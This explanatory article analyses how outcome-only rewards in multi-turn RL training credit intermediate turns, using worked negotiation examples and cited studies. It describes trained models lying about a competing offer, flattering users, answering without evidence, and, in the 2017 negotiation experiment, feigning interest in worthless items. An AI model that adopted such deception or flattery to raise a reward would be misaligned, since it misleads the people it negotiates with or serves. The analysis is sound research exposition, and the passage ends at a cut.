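# What outcome-only rewards reinforce in the intermediate turns of multi-turn dialogue training

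## How a score for the end of a conversation trains every turn

In outcome-only dialogue training, a language model holds complete conversations, and developers score only how each one ends. The score might be the price agreed in a sale, a student's test mark after tutoring, or a customer's mood at the end of a support chat. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the behaviour that earned higher rewards.

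Reinforcement learning for language models developed around single answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes the standard setup, in which the model writes one answer to a prompt from a fixed dataset, the answer gets one score, and nothing in the answer affects the next prompt. In a conversation, the model's second message changes the other party's reply, and so changes what the model can sensibly write in its third. An early message affects the final score only through everything that comes after it, and the score does not show which message made the difference.

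### One training step

Suppose a model is learning to buy a second-hand bicycle. Its budget is $100, the seller will not go below $60, and neither knows the other's limit. The example is invented, but the scoring rule comes from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, in which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer on several hundred real products.

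The seller in such experiments is usually a user simulator, another language model that stands in for the people the trained model will later talk to. Developers tend to freeze the simulator so that only one side learns. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a fixed opponent. They reasoned that this keeps the link between behaviour and reward stable, and that two models learning together can develop degenerate habits.

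The buyer is the model being trained, also called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible reply given the conversation so far. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to those probabilities, so playing the same scenario four times produces four different conversations. Each complete conversation is called a rollout. A turn is one buyer message together with the history it answers, so a six-turn negotiation has six buyer messages with the seller's replies in between.

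In one rollout the buyer opens at $50. In its second turn it points to the worn tyres and offers $55. In its third it falsely claims that a neighbour is selling a similar bicycle for $65. In its fourth it asks how old the brakes are, which has no effect on the negotiation. It raises its offer to $70 in the fifth and accepts the seller's price of $72 in the sixth.

A program then computes the reward by subtracting the price from the budget and dividing by the gap between the budget and the seller's cost, which gives (100 − 72) / (100 − 60) = 0.7. A price of $60 would have earned 1, and $100 would have earned 0. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a conversation without a deal also earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the conversation ends immediately with a reward of −1.

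Whether a reward of 0.7 is good depends on what was expected. Suppose the other three rollouts end at $80, at $92 and without a deal, for rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The average of all four rewards, 0.35, serves as the expected reward. The $72 rollout beat that average, so it has a positive advantage, which is how much better a turn or rollout did than expected. Training then makes the buyer's replies in that rollout more likely in similar situations. The rollout without a deal has a negative advantage, so its replies become less likely.

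This comparison within a group is the core of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems with 64 sampled answers per question. Groups in dialogue training are smaller because each member is a whole conversation; Bergemann and colleagues used eight. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, including those in the remark about the tyres, the lie about the neighbour and the pointless question about the brakes. If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero.

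An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its expectation from a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from the conversation so far. The critic might predict 0.3 just before the lie and 0.6 just before the question about the brakes, because the seller dropped its price in between. In the simplest version of the calculation, the final 0.7 exceeds the prediction by 0.4 for the lie and by 0.1 for the question. A critic can therefore give turns different amounts of credit, though in this case the lie would get the most. Lambert notes that the critic is typically another copy of the language model, which takes up memory, and that researchers have not settled how best to train one. GRPO is appealing largely because it avoids these problems.

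Whichever algorithm they use, developers keep the other party's words out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. *MIMESIS* (2026), a project on learned user simulators, does this, as does *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), which trained sellers of four sizes. When a buyer is being trained, the seller's messages stay in the history it reads, but the update does not adjust their probabilities. Without this masking, rewarding a good deal would also train the buyer to write the seller's messages. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that developers of models that search the web mask documents inserted into the conversation for a similar reason.

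Two mechanisms limit how far each update moves the model. First, PPO and GRPO stop pushing a token's probability once it has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, until the next batch of conversations. Second, a KL penalty grows as the policy's reply probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A larger weight on this penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point. Tabacof and Joglekar set the weight at 0.04, while Bergemann and colleagues used 0.05 for their smaller model and 0.005 for their larger one. Because the penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, it discourages useful changes as much as harmful ones.

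Then the cycle repeats with the updated policy. Tabacof and Joglekar ran 128 conversations per step, and their longest runs lasted 104 steps, or about 13,000 conversations each.

### Outcome reward and process reward

The 0.7 for the bicycle is an outcome reward, a score that depends only on how the conversation ends. A process reward scores an intermediate turn for its own quality or effect. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two for mathematics, where the outcome version gives one reward at the end of an answer and the process version gives one at the end of each reasoning step.

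A process reward would give the bicycle conversation up to six scores, and which remarks it favours would depend largely on what those scores measure. A judge model that grades honesty and relevance would score the remark about the tyres higher than the lie. A rule that rewards every dollar the seller comes down would score the lie higher if it lowered the price more. Lambert draws a related distinction for reasoning problems, where the usual labels record whether a step is correct, which is not necessarily the same as whether the model is on the right path.

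A reward given at the end of a conversation can still include scores for individual turns. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a terminal reward, which contains only the outcome, from a delayed reward, which adds up scores for intermediate turns and gives the total at the end. Basic GRPO treats both as one number per rollout, but a delayed reward reflects the designer's opinion of individual turns. *MUSE* (2026), which trains a user simulator, provides a clear example of a delayed reward. A learned model scores every utterance, and the average becomes the score for the session.

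Many negotiation rewards combine the outcome with other criteria. Bergemann and colleagues use a reward that runs from 0 to 2.5, of which the deal contributes at most 1. The rest is for well-formed commands that execute properly and for consistency, such as not accepting worse terms than the model turned down earlier. Tabacof and Joglekar come much closer to a pure outcome reward. Their seller's reward is its share of the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus at most 0.05 for malformed turns and at most 0.05 for prolonging the conversation.

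### Three signals that look alike

People who speak of training on outcomes may mean a computed result, a user's report or a learned prediction.

The simplest kind of final score is computed directly from the result. In a negotiation, for example, a program calculates the reward from the agreed price. This reward is strictly outcome-only, because two conversations that end in the same deal earn the same reward, whatever happened in earlier turns.

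A user's report is a rating or a mood that a real or simulated user gives when the conversation ends. If it describes the user's state at that moment, it is an outcome like any other. A rating of the whole conversation can also reflect a particular turn. The bicycle seller might be content with $72 and still give two stars out of five because the story about the neighbour was annoying. The rating doesn't identify the turn responsible, and GRPO spreads it over all six turns as it would a price. It is therefore still an outcome-only signal for credit assignment, the division of the final reward among the turns. It stops being one if the user rates each message and the developer averages the ratings. Unlike a computed result, a user's report measures the user's reaction, which can be favourable even when the user has done badly.

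For a learned prediction, the developer trains a model on finished conversations with known results. The model learns to estimate the result from the conversation up to a given point, and the developer then rewards single replies according to that estimate. Although every label in the training data came from an ending, this is not an outcome-only reward, because it goes to replies that resemble those in successful conversations. The buyer can be rewarded for a promising third turn even if the sale later falls through.

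Using an outcome reward model to score single turns departs from outcome-only training, despite the model's name. In Lambert's usage, such a model learns from final labels but produces an estimate at every token. A critic makes a similar prediction, which PPO uses as a baseline to compare with the reward received. Adding a critic to the bicycle example therefore leaves the reward outcome-only and changes only how the credit is divided.

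### Why developers score only the ending

The most obvious reason to score only the end of a conversation is that it takes less work. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of training needs no expert demonstrations, only tasks, reference answers and a reliable way to check the model's answers against them. A negotiation needs even less, since it can be scored from the deal and the two parties' private limits. Scoring every turn would take far more work. The sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained could write up to 12 messages per conversation, so a judge would have had to assess up to 1,536 messages at every training step.

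An outcome can also be easy to check. Lambert and others call training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" when a checking function replaces the learned model of human preferences. Dialogue has to be structured before such a function can check it, because a price in free text may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore had their models make offers through separate commands. Liu and colleagues had each reply end in a formal move with a price attached. They also intercepted any seller message that went below the seller's cost, so that the buyer could not profit from the simulator's mistakes.

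In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a further argument against using human ratings to train negotiators. They argue that human raters tend to reward agreeableness, which costs a negotiator money, and they train on deal profit instead. Because their objection is to what ratings measure, it would apply just as much to a single rating at the end of a chat.

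The reason for outcome-only rewards most specific to this kind of training is that they leave tactics open. To score the buyer's second turn, a designer must decide whether low offers are wise or how fast a buyer should concede. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided such scores because a judge or a concession rule "bakes in the strategy prior the policy should learn". The multi-buyer study cites mathematics and programming as precedents, where rewards for correct results have led models to solutions that supervisors might not have anticipated. Scoring single steps also gives a model more to exploit. Li and colleagues warn that frequent process rewards can lead to reward hacking, where the model collects the reward without doing the task properly.

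Wei and colleagues object that a model trained only on a final score may never learn which of its early actions helped. Methods such as the one in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) add a turn-level signal to the outcome reward.

Scoring only the ending still reflects the designer's preferences, because someone has to decide what score a failed negotiation gets. Suppose the bicycle seller refuses to go below $99. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, accepting earns 0.025 and walking away earns 0, so the buyer's choice barely changes the reward. Tabacof and Joglekar subtract 0.3 for a failed negotiation. With that penalty, accepting the seller's price would earn 0.325 more than walking away, thirteen times the original difference, and the pressure to concede would grow accordingly.

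Neither rule has a term for honesty. If the lie about the neighbour and the true remark about the tyres lower the final price by the same amount, they raise the reward by the same amount. The result also depends on the other party in the negotiation. Tabacof and Joglekar say their own coded reward is still a proxy, because it measures success against one pool of frozen buyers, and a policy under enough pressure will exploit that pool.

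## How much credit an intermediate turn receives

In the bicycle negotiation, basic GRPO gives the pointless question about the brakes the same positive advantage as the remark about the tyres. But the buyer also asks about the brakes in negotiations that go badly, and there the question gets a negative advantage. Whether training makes the question more common depends on how these positive and negative updates add up over thousands of conversations.

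### The policy gradient for a final score

PPO and GRPO both build on the policy gradient, a formula for the direction of parameter change that raises the model's average reward fastest. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO from it for a model that writes a single answer. The same derivation works with whole turns in place of tokens.

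The history before the model's turn t is hₜ, the model's reply is aₜ, and the policy assigns that reply probability π(aₜ | hₜ). The probability P of a complete conversation is the probability of drawing its scenario multiplied by the probability of every reply, from both the policy and the other party. The average reward J is the sum of P × R over all possible conversations, where R is the final score.

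No algorithm can add up all possible conversations, so the gradient has to take a form that a sample can estimate. Calculus supplies one, because the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. With ∇ for the gradient and E for the average over the conversations that the policy produces, this gives

∇J = E[ R · ∇ log P ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Neither the choice of scenario nor the frozen simulator's replies depend on the policy's parameters, so their gradients are zero. Only the policy's own turns remain:

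∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · R ]

For each turn t, ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction that makes the reply aₜ more likely after the history hₜ. The final score sets how far the update moves in that direction.

Subtracting an expected reward b, the baseline, makes the estimate steadier without changing its average. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so a change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. Averaged over the replies the policy might give, ∇ log π is therefore exactly zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero. The result is

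∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · (R − b) ]

GRPO uses the mean reward of the group as b. Neither R nor this mean changes from turn to turn, so every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, as Mishra and colleagues prove. Because the mean includes the rollout's own reward, the average update shrinks, to three quarters of its full size in a group of four, but its direction stays the same. As Wei and colleagues write it, GRPO also divides R − b by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives advantages a similar size in every scenario.

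### Bad turns in successful conversations

Consider a single turn with a fixed history hₜ. Let Q(hₜ, a) be the average final score when the model gives reply a and then continues as it normally would. A proof in OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of an online course, establishes that Q can replace the sampled score without altering the average update. The expected update for the turn is then the sum, over all possible replies a, of

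π(a | hₜ) · ∇ log π(a | hₜ) · (Q(hₜ, a) − b)

If the choice of reply makes no difference to the result, Q is the same for every a. Q then factors out of the sum, and the remaining terms add up to zero, as they did for the baseline, so the turn's expected update is zero. The OpenAI course uses the same reasoning to prove that an action gets no credit, on average, for rewards that arrived before it.

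In any one batch, though, the update is rarely zero. The question about the brakes has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.35 = +0.35 in the bicycle group, so the update makes it more likely. In another group, the same question could by chance have a negative advantage, and the update would make it less likely. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course, describes this kind of estimate as "Unbiased but very noisy".

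Outcome-only training reinforces the bad turns in any one successful conversation, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen them on average. Critics often raise the first point. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a general version of it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. Karpathy said that when an attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning raises the probability of "every single thing you did along the way", wrong turnings included, and called the result noise.

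Suppose the model makes a blunder in half of its conversations, and succeeds in 40% of the conversations with the blunder and 60% of those without it. The baseline is 0.5, so the blunder gets an advantage of +0.5 in each success and −0.5 in each failure. Its average advantage is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1. Training therefore makes the blunder rarer, even though it gets a positive advantage in 40% of the conversations that contain it.

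A poor reply can have a positive average advantage and still become less common. GRPO's baseline is the reward expected at the start of the conversation, and the buyer's prospects may have improved since then. If the seller has just mentioned that the bicycle must be sold today, a poor reply might lead to an average reward of 0.6 and a good one to 0.8, while the group mean is 0.5. The average advantages are then +0.1 and +0.3, but raising the probability of one reply lowers that of the other, so the good reply becomes more common and the poor one less common.

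Mishra and colleagues warn that using the starting expectation at later turns introduces a bias, which they derive for tasks with a reward at every step. But the discrepancy depends only on the history, and by their own argument about baselines, such a term adds nothing to the average update. It makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it toward any reply.

The averaging only filters out turns that are bad for the score. If the lie about the neighbour lowers the price more than the buyer's other replies would, its Q is above average, and training on more conversations will reinforce the lie with more certainty.

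### Flattery in the first turn

Suppose four rollouts of one scenario score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model flatters the user in the first turn of rollouts 1, 2 and 3, and opens plainly in rollout 4. The advantages for the flattering openings sum to +1 + 1 − 1 = +1, and the advantage for the plain one is −1, so the update makes flattery more likely.

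These four results are no evidence that flattery helped. If flattery has no effect, the one plain opening was equally likely to occur in a successful or a failed rollout. If it had occurred in rollout 1, the flattering openings would have received a total of −1. Over many groups, the two cases balance. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives that, for rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's update is proportional to the average gradient of the successful rollouts minus the average gradient of the failed ones. The contributions from a habit that is equally common in both therefore cancel out.

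Now suppose that flattery raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 and that the model uses it half the time. The average reward is 0.55, so flattery has an expected advantage of 0.6 − 0.55 = +0.05 and a plain opening has one of −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is again close to 0.5, roughly doubles both figures.

The +0.05 is the same regardless of why flattery works, because the calculation uses only how often each opening leads to a high score. Flattery might put a nervous student at ease, exploit a quirk of the user simulator, or, if the reward is a user's rating, appeal to a user who enjoys praise.

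This effect is small compared with the noise. In any one conversation, R − b is either +0.45 or −0.55, about ten times the average effect. It would take about 400 conversations for the difference between the two success rates to reach twice its standard error. In a single training step of 128 conversations, the number Tabacof and Joglekar used, flattery would have the higher success rate roughly seven times in eight. A real effect of ten percentage points can therefore be distinguished from chance within a few steps, while a smaller one takes longer.

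As flattery spreads, its advantage shrinks. Once the model flatters in 90% of conversations, the average reward is 0.59, so flattery has an advantage of only +0.01 and a plain opening has one of −0.09. Flattery is as effective as before, but the baseline has risen almost to the average reward for flattery. At that rate, all eight rollouts in a group begin with flattery 43% of the time, and such a group can't be used to compare the two openings.

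### Credit from a critic

Suppose PPO's critic predicts a final reward of 0.50 before the model's first turn, 0.45 after the user replies, and 0.65 after the second exchange. The conversation ends after the model's third turn with a reward of 1. One way to assign credit is to give each turn the change in predicted reward that follows it, using the actual reward instead of a prediction after the final turn.

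| Turn | Prediction before the turn | Next prediction or final reward | Change in prediction | Final reward minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 | +0.55 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.00 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

The three changes add up to 0.50, which is how far the result exceeded the first prediction. The last column gives the simpler calculation from the bicycle example. Only the change in prediction gives the first turn negative credit in this successful conversation.

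PPO usually blends the two calculations using generalized advantage estimation. Each turn's credit is its own change plus the changes from later turns, with each later change multiplied by a number λ between 0 and 1 once for every turn ahead. With λ = 0 a turn gets only its own change, and with λ = 1 it gets the final reward minus the prediction. With λ = 0.5 the three turns get about +0.14, +0.38 and +0.35, which is enough to make the first turn's small negative credit positive.

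Each change in the critic's prediction also depends partly on chance variation in the other party's reply. If the simulated user happens to give a discouraging answer, the prediction drops even if the model's turn was sensible. This variation averages out over many conversations when the critic is accurate.

When the critic is wrong, some error remains in the credit each turn receives. Suppose a compliment has no effect and the expected reward stays at 0.50, but the critic predicts 0.65 after it. With λ = 0, the compliment receives +0.15 on average, and the next turn receives 0.15 less than it should because it starts from the inflated prediction. This shift in credit recurs in every batch until the critic's prediction improves.

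With λ = 1, the only critic prediction used in the compliment's credit is the one made before it, so the inflated prediction afterward does not affect that credit. The inflated prediction becomes the baseline for the next turn, where its error adds noise but no bias. A high λ therefore gives more protection against a poor critic, while a low λ reduces noise if the critic is good.

A critic might overrate compliments because it learns from finished conversations. If the model tends to praise cheerful users, and cheerful users tend to agree anyway, compliments and good endings will often occur together. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and related techniques, and classifies critics as predictive proxies unless someone has checked them against what happens when the model acts differently. Zhang also constructs a case in which a hidden factor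 determines the model's action, and shows that the text, actions and rewards aren't enough to determine even whether the action helped or hurt.

Dialogue training avoids the pure form of that problem because the policy samples each reply based only on the conversation so far. Given that conversation, the choice of reply doesn't depend on the user's hidden state, just as a coin toss in a randomised trial doesn't depend on the patient's condition. GRPO keeps this protection because it uses the rewards directly, but a critic that treats different histories as the same can lose it.

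### How chance effects become habits

Random drift is one way a model can collapse into set phrases. The credit for a habit that doesn't affect the result should cancel out over enough conversations, but the policy changes after every batch. Suppose conversations with flattering openings happen to score higher in one batch, and the update raises the share of such openings from 50% to 52%. If flattery makes no difference, the reward does not push the share back. Later batches move it up or down at random, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, pulls it towards the starting model. If the share drifts close to 100%, plain openings rarely appear in a group, so the model seldom gets a chance to learn that they work equally well.

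Small groups add to the randomness. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that using the mean of G rollouts as the baseline inflates the variance of the advantage by a factor of 1 + 1/G compared with the best possible baseline. The increase is 25% for a group of four and 12.5% for a group of eight, so the imperfect baseline is a fairly minor problem. Most of the noise comes from having few conversations in which a habit and a good result can coincide, and quadrupling the number of conversations halves that noise.

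The policy gradient has a separate term for each turn, but all turns use the same parameters. An update that makes praise more likely at the start of a tutoring session will probably also make it more likely in the third turn, and in a customer support chat. A chance association between a behavior and reward in one scenario can therefore change what the model writes in others. Sharing parameters is still worthwhile because useful behaviors spread in the same way.

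An experiment by Mishra and colleagues suggests that the rollouts in a group may differ little in their effect. They trained Nemotron-4B, an NVIDIA language model, on school mathematics problems with two, four or eight rollouts per problem and recorded how each rollout contributed to the update. The contributions varied along only about two independent directions at every group size, although eight rollouts could in principle have varied along seven. The researchers suggest that GRPO strengthens successful answers as whole templates, but they did not test that interpretation. Single answers to mathematics problems may also be more alike than conversations are.

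Repetition within a conversation makes chance effects larger. If the model compliments the user in five of its six turns, all five compliments get the same advantage because they depend on one score, so their total effect is five times that of one compliment. If each compliment were scored independently, the chance effects would partly cancel, and their total would typically be about 2.2 times the size of one. The probability of a stock phrase that recurs in every reply can therefore drift much further by chance than that of a remark the model makes once.

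In the formula that Wei and colleagues give for GRPO, each rollout's contribution is an average over its tokens, so a token in a long conversation counts for less than one in a short conversation. More data will not remove this effect of length normalization. Suppose half of all conversations succeed whether or not the model opens with flattery. Conversations with a plain opening all run to 300 tokens. With a flattering opening, successes run to 300 tokens but failures run to 600. Training then favors flattery, because each token in the flattering opening is penalized half as much in a failure as it is rewarded in a success.

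With advantages of +1 and −1, the average weight on each token of a plain opening is 0.5/300 − 0.5/300 = 0. For a flattering opening, it is 0.5/300 − 0.5/600, or about +0.0008. Training therefore favours flattery, even though flattery makes failures longer and success no more likely. A habit that affects neither the result nor the length still has an expected update of zero. Developers can also divide by a fixed length. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* covers this option alongside averages per sequence and per token.

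### Groups with identical rewards

If all four rewards in the bicycle group had been equal, every advantage would have been zero. The same happens whenever all the conversations in a group succeed or all fail. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the update then vanishes, leaving only the KL penalty, if there is one. Such a group provides no information about which turns were better, even if one conversation was honest, another was full of flattery and a third relied on a lie.

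Groups with no failures become more common as the model approaches consistent success. At a success rate of 90%, a group of eight has a 43% chance of containing no failures, and at 95% the chance is 66%. When one conversation in the group does fail, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about −2.6, while each of the seven successes gets about +0.4. Training then makes whatever the model wrote in the failed conversation noticeably less likely.

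Small differences in reward can have a large effect for the same reason. Suppose three bicycle negotiations end at $72 and the fourth at $72.40, for rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of about +0.6 and the fourth about −1.7. The forty-cent difference produces as large an update as if the fourth negotiation had ended without a deal.

A critic can still assign credit when every conversation in the batch gets the same score. The credits of −0.05, +0.20 and +0.35 would not change if all the other conversations had also scored 1, because each result is compared with the critic's predictions, not with the other conversations.

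### Search agents that answer without evidence

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Qirui Liu, Hao Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measured how outcome-only rewards assign credit to useful and useless intermediate turns. A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine over several turns and then answers a question. The rule for assigning credit is the same as in dialogue, but a search engine can't be swayed by praise or pressure, so the study's percentages don't show how often a model will flatter or mislead people.

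The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with Search-R1, an existing recipe that rewards the model when its final answer matches the reference answer. They used GRPO with five rollouts per question and up to five turns per rollout. They sorted the rollouts by whether any search result contained the reference answer and whether the final answer was correct.

In two of the four combinations, the reward matched the search result because the model either found the evidence and answered correctly or found nothing and answered wrongly. When the model found the evidence but answered wrongly, outcome-only training made the successful search less likely, along with the wrong answer. Training also reinforced fruitless searches, and the unsupported answers that followed them, when the model found nothing but answered correctly from memory or by luck.

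Such unsupported correct answers were rare, at 2–3% of the rollouts in the training logs, but they took up a larger share of the text that received positive credit. When the researchers ran the model on a sample of test questions at several stages of training, unsupported answers made up about 9% of the text in correct rollouts before training and 11% after 900 steps, measured in tokens. Including the searches that the model made after it had found the answer raises the share to 33–40%. Between 38% and 51% of the text in searches that led to the evidence belonged to rollouts with a wrong final answer.

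Qirui Liu and colleagues also derive how much credit the rollouts that found evidence receive in total. For rewards of 0 and 1, the sum of their advantages is

n · p · (1 − p) · Δ / σ

Here n is the number of rollouts in the group, p is the share that found evidence, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and Δ is the accuracy of rollouts with evidence minus the accuracy of those without. The formula works for any behaviour that appears in some rollouts but not others. In the flattery example it gives 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 × (2/3) / 0.5 = 1, the same total as before. If the model answers correctly from memory as often as it does with evidence, Δ is zero and finding evidence receives no net credit.

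The researchers use this to explain why their model became more accurate without relying more on evidence. Its average score on seven question sets rose from 14.0% to 37.4%. On one of them, Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, the share of correct answers with supporting evidence fell sharply, from 84.0% (21 of 25) to 42.9% (15 of 35). But averaged over all seven sets, the share rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, and in a larger, 30-billion-parameter model it rose from 89.3% to 92.3%.

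Poor credit assignment is only part of the explanation. The reward was for correct answers, so even perfect credit assignment would give no credit to a search that leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged. But when the researchers adjusted the credit by at most 10%, mainly in favour of searches that found evidence, the small model's accuracy rose by a further 5.7 percentage points. The original training had apparently also failed to encourage searches that would have produced more correct answers.

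## Pressing and conceding in negotiations scored by the final deal

A model presses in a negotiation when it pushes the other party towards its own goal, for instance with an extreme offer, a claim that an offer is final, a repeated demand or an emotional appeal. It concedes when it gives up part of its position to secure agreement. Pressing tends to get the model better terms, while conceding tends to make agreement more likely, so a reward computed from the final deal can reinforce either.

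### When pressing pays

Suppose pressing closes 60% of negotiations and earns a reward of 0.7 when it does, while conceding closes 90% and earns 0.5. If a failed negotiation earns 0, pressing averages 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and conceding averages 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so training slightly favours conceding.

Suppose a failed negotiation carries a penalty of 0.3, the value Tabacof and Joglekar used for their sellers. Pressing fails 40% of the time, so its average drops by 0.12 to 0.30. Conceding fails only 10% of the time, so its average drops by 0.03 to 0.42. If the other party gives in more often, so that pressing closes 80% of negotiations, pressing has the higher average with or without the penalty.

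| Result of a failed negotiation | Conceding, 90% closed | Pressing, 60% closed | Pressing, 80% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 0 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Costs 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Pressing has to close about 64% of negotiations to match conceding without the penalty, and 72% with it. The designer's payoff rule sets this threshold, but whether pressing reaches it depends on the training partner.

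The penalty also makes the gap easier to detect. If the model uses each tactic half the time, the original gap of 0.03 reaches twice its standard error after about 1,250 negotiations, while the gap of 0.12 with the penalty does so after about 165.

A model faces a version of this choice at every turn. Suppose the seller's latest price would give the buyer a reward of 0.5, and the buyer can accept it or hold out for a price worth 0.7. If holding out either succeeds or ends the negotiation, it has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%. With the penalty, the threshold rises to 0.8 / 1.0, or 80%. But if the seller leaves its offer open after a refusal, the buyer can press for more and still accept 0.5 a turn later. Pressing early then carries no risk, and training against such a seller will reinforce it.

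### A training partner that gave in more than people did

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook AI Research ran an early experiment of this kind, using neural networks far smaller than today's language models. Two parties divided a set of books, hats and balls. Each had its own private values for the items, totaling 10 points, and both got 0 if they failed to agree.

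The model first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It then practised about 4,000 times against a fixed copy of itself, with policy gradient updates based on its final score. The researchers also tested a planning step for when the model is in use, in which it drafts ten possible replies, simulates five continuations of each and sends the reply with the best average result.

Pressing raised the model's score against its training partner, the imitation model, but lowered it against people. Against the imitation model, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 5.4 to 7.1 points and the agreement rate slightly, from 87.9% to 89.9%. With people, the agreement rate fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. The trained model's deals with people were a little better, at 6.4 points instead of 6.2, but its average over all negotiations with them fell from 4.7 to 4.3.

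The planning step made the model press harder still. With both training and planning, it earned 8.0 points per deal with people but reached agreement in only 57.2% of negotiations, so it averaged 4.6 points across all of them. Its conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues report that people often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to an uncompromising opponent. Planning contributed to these results, so they overstate the effect of the outcome reward alone.

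The models that optimized for a high score tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people. The model with both training and planning sometimes opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners. A plausible explanation from the researchers is that such words usually came at the end of the human negotiations and the partner rarely kept bargaining afterward, so the model could treat them as a sign that its offer would succeed.

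The models also feigned interest in worthless items. In one negotiation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the model, while the books and the ball were worth nothing. The model proposed taking everything except the ball. When the other side refused, it gave up the books as if this were a concession, kept both hats and scored 10 points. Lewis and colleagues describe this behaviour as deception that nobody had designed, and report numerous cases but no rate. The reward depended only on the final division, so it did not penalise pretending to want the books.

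### From low offers to deadlock and back

A much larger model switched between pressing and conceding several times in a single training run. Liu and colleagues, whose scoring rule the bicycle example uses, started both buyer and seller from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained only the buyer, without a KL penalty. Each iteration included eight negotiations for each of 64 products, 512 in all, and the buyer could send at most six messages per negotiation.

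The untrained buyer tended to open with offers close to its budget. Lower offers led to cheaper purchases and higher rewards, so its opening offers fell steeply over the first 12 iterations.

Between iterations 12 and 20, the offers became so low that the seller kept refusing. The conversations grew longer, and the share that ended in a deal fell to its lowest of the run. The average reward stalled because the occasional bargain earned a lot but the many failures earned 0.

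From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered. Its opening offers then fell again until training ended at iteration 60, but this time the deal rate stayed around 90%.

GRPO can help a model escape such a deadlock. Suppose that in a group of eight negotiations, four buyers open very low and only one of them gets a deal, worth 0.9. The other four open at a moderate price, and three of them get deals worth 0.6. Failed negotiations score 0, so the group mean is about 0.34. The 0.9 deal has the largest advantage, at +0.56, but the advantages of the four low openings add up to −0.45, while those of the four moderate ones add up to +0.45. Moderate openings therefore become more common. This recovery requires the model to keep varying its offers, because if all eight openings were equally low, the group would contain no higher opening to reinforce.

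Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 new products before and after training. They measured the buyer's share of the surplus, which is the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost, only in completed deals.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 24% | 84% |
| Offers above budget | 10.4% | 0.1% |
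| Average reward | 0.01 | 0.77 |

The trained buyer closed both more deals and better ones, partly because the untrained buyer also failed in ways that had little to do with hard bargaining. For example, the untrained buyer sometimes offered more than its budget, and training removed nearly all such offers.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. They say the buyer learned to keep the seller engaged over longer conversations, so its low offers no longer caused deadlock. The evidence for this is weaker than for the change in prices. They report in the main text that conversations grew longer in this phase, but in their separate analysis of negotiations where a deal was possible, length peaked at around iteration 20 and later settled at a lower level. They also did not test the same sequence of offers with plain wording, so the seller may have responded mostly to the numbers.

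The buyer's tactics also worked on a seller it had not trained against. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it reached a deal in 75.0% of negotiations and earned an average reward of 0.41. When GPT-5.4 played the buyer against the same seller, it reached a deal in 91.4% but earned only 0.18. The trained buyer made fewer deals but got better prices, which raised its average reward, as pressing does in the right-hand column of the first table. That reward was only about half of what it earned against its training partner. The study also did not include human sellers, who had proved much less patient in 2017.

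### "I can go no higher"

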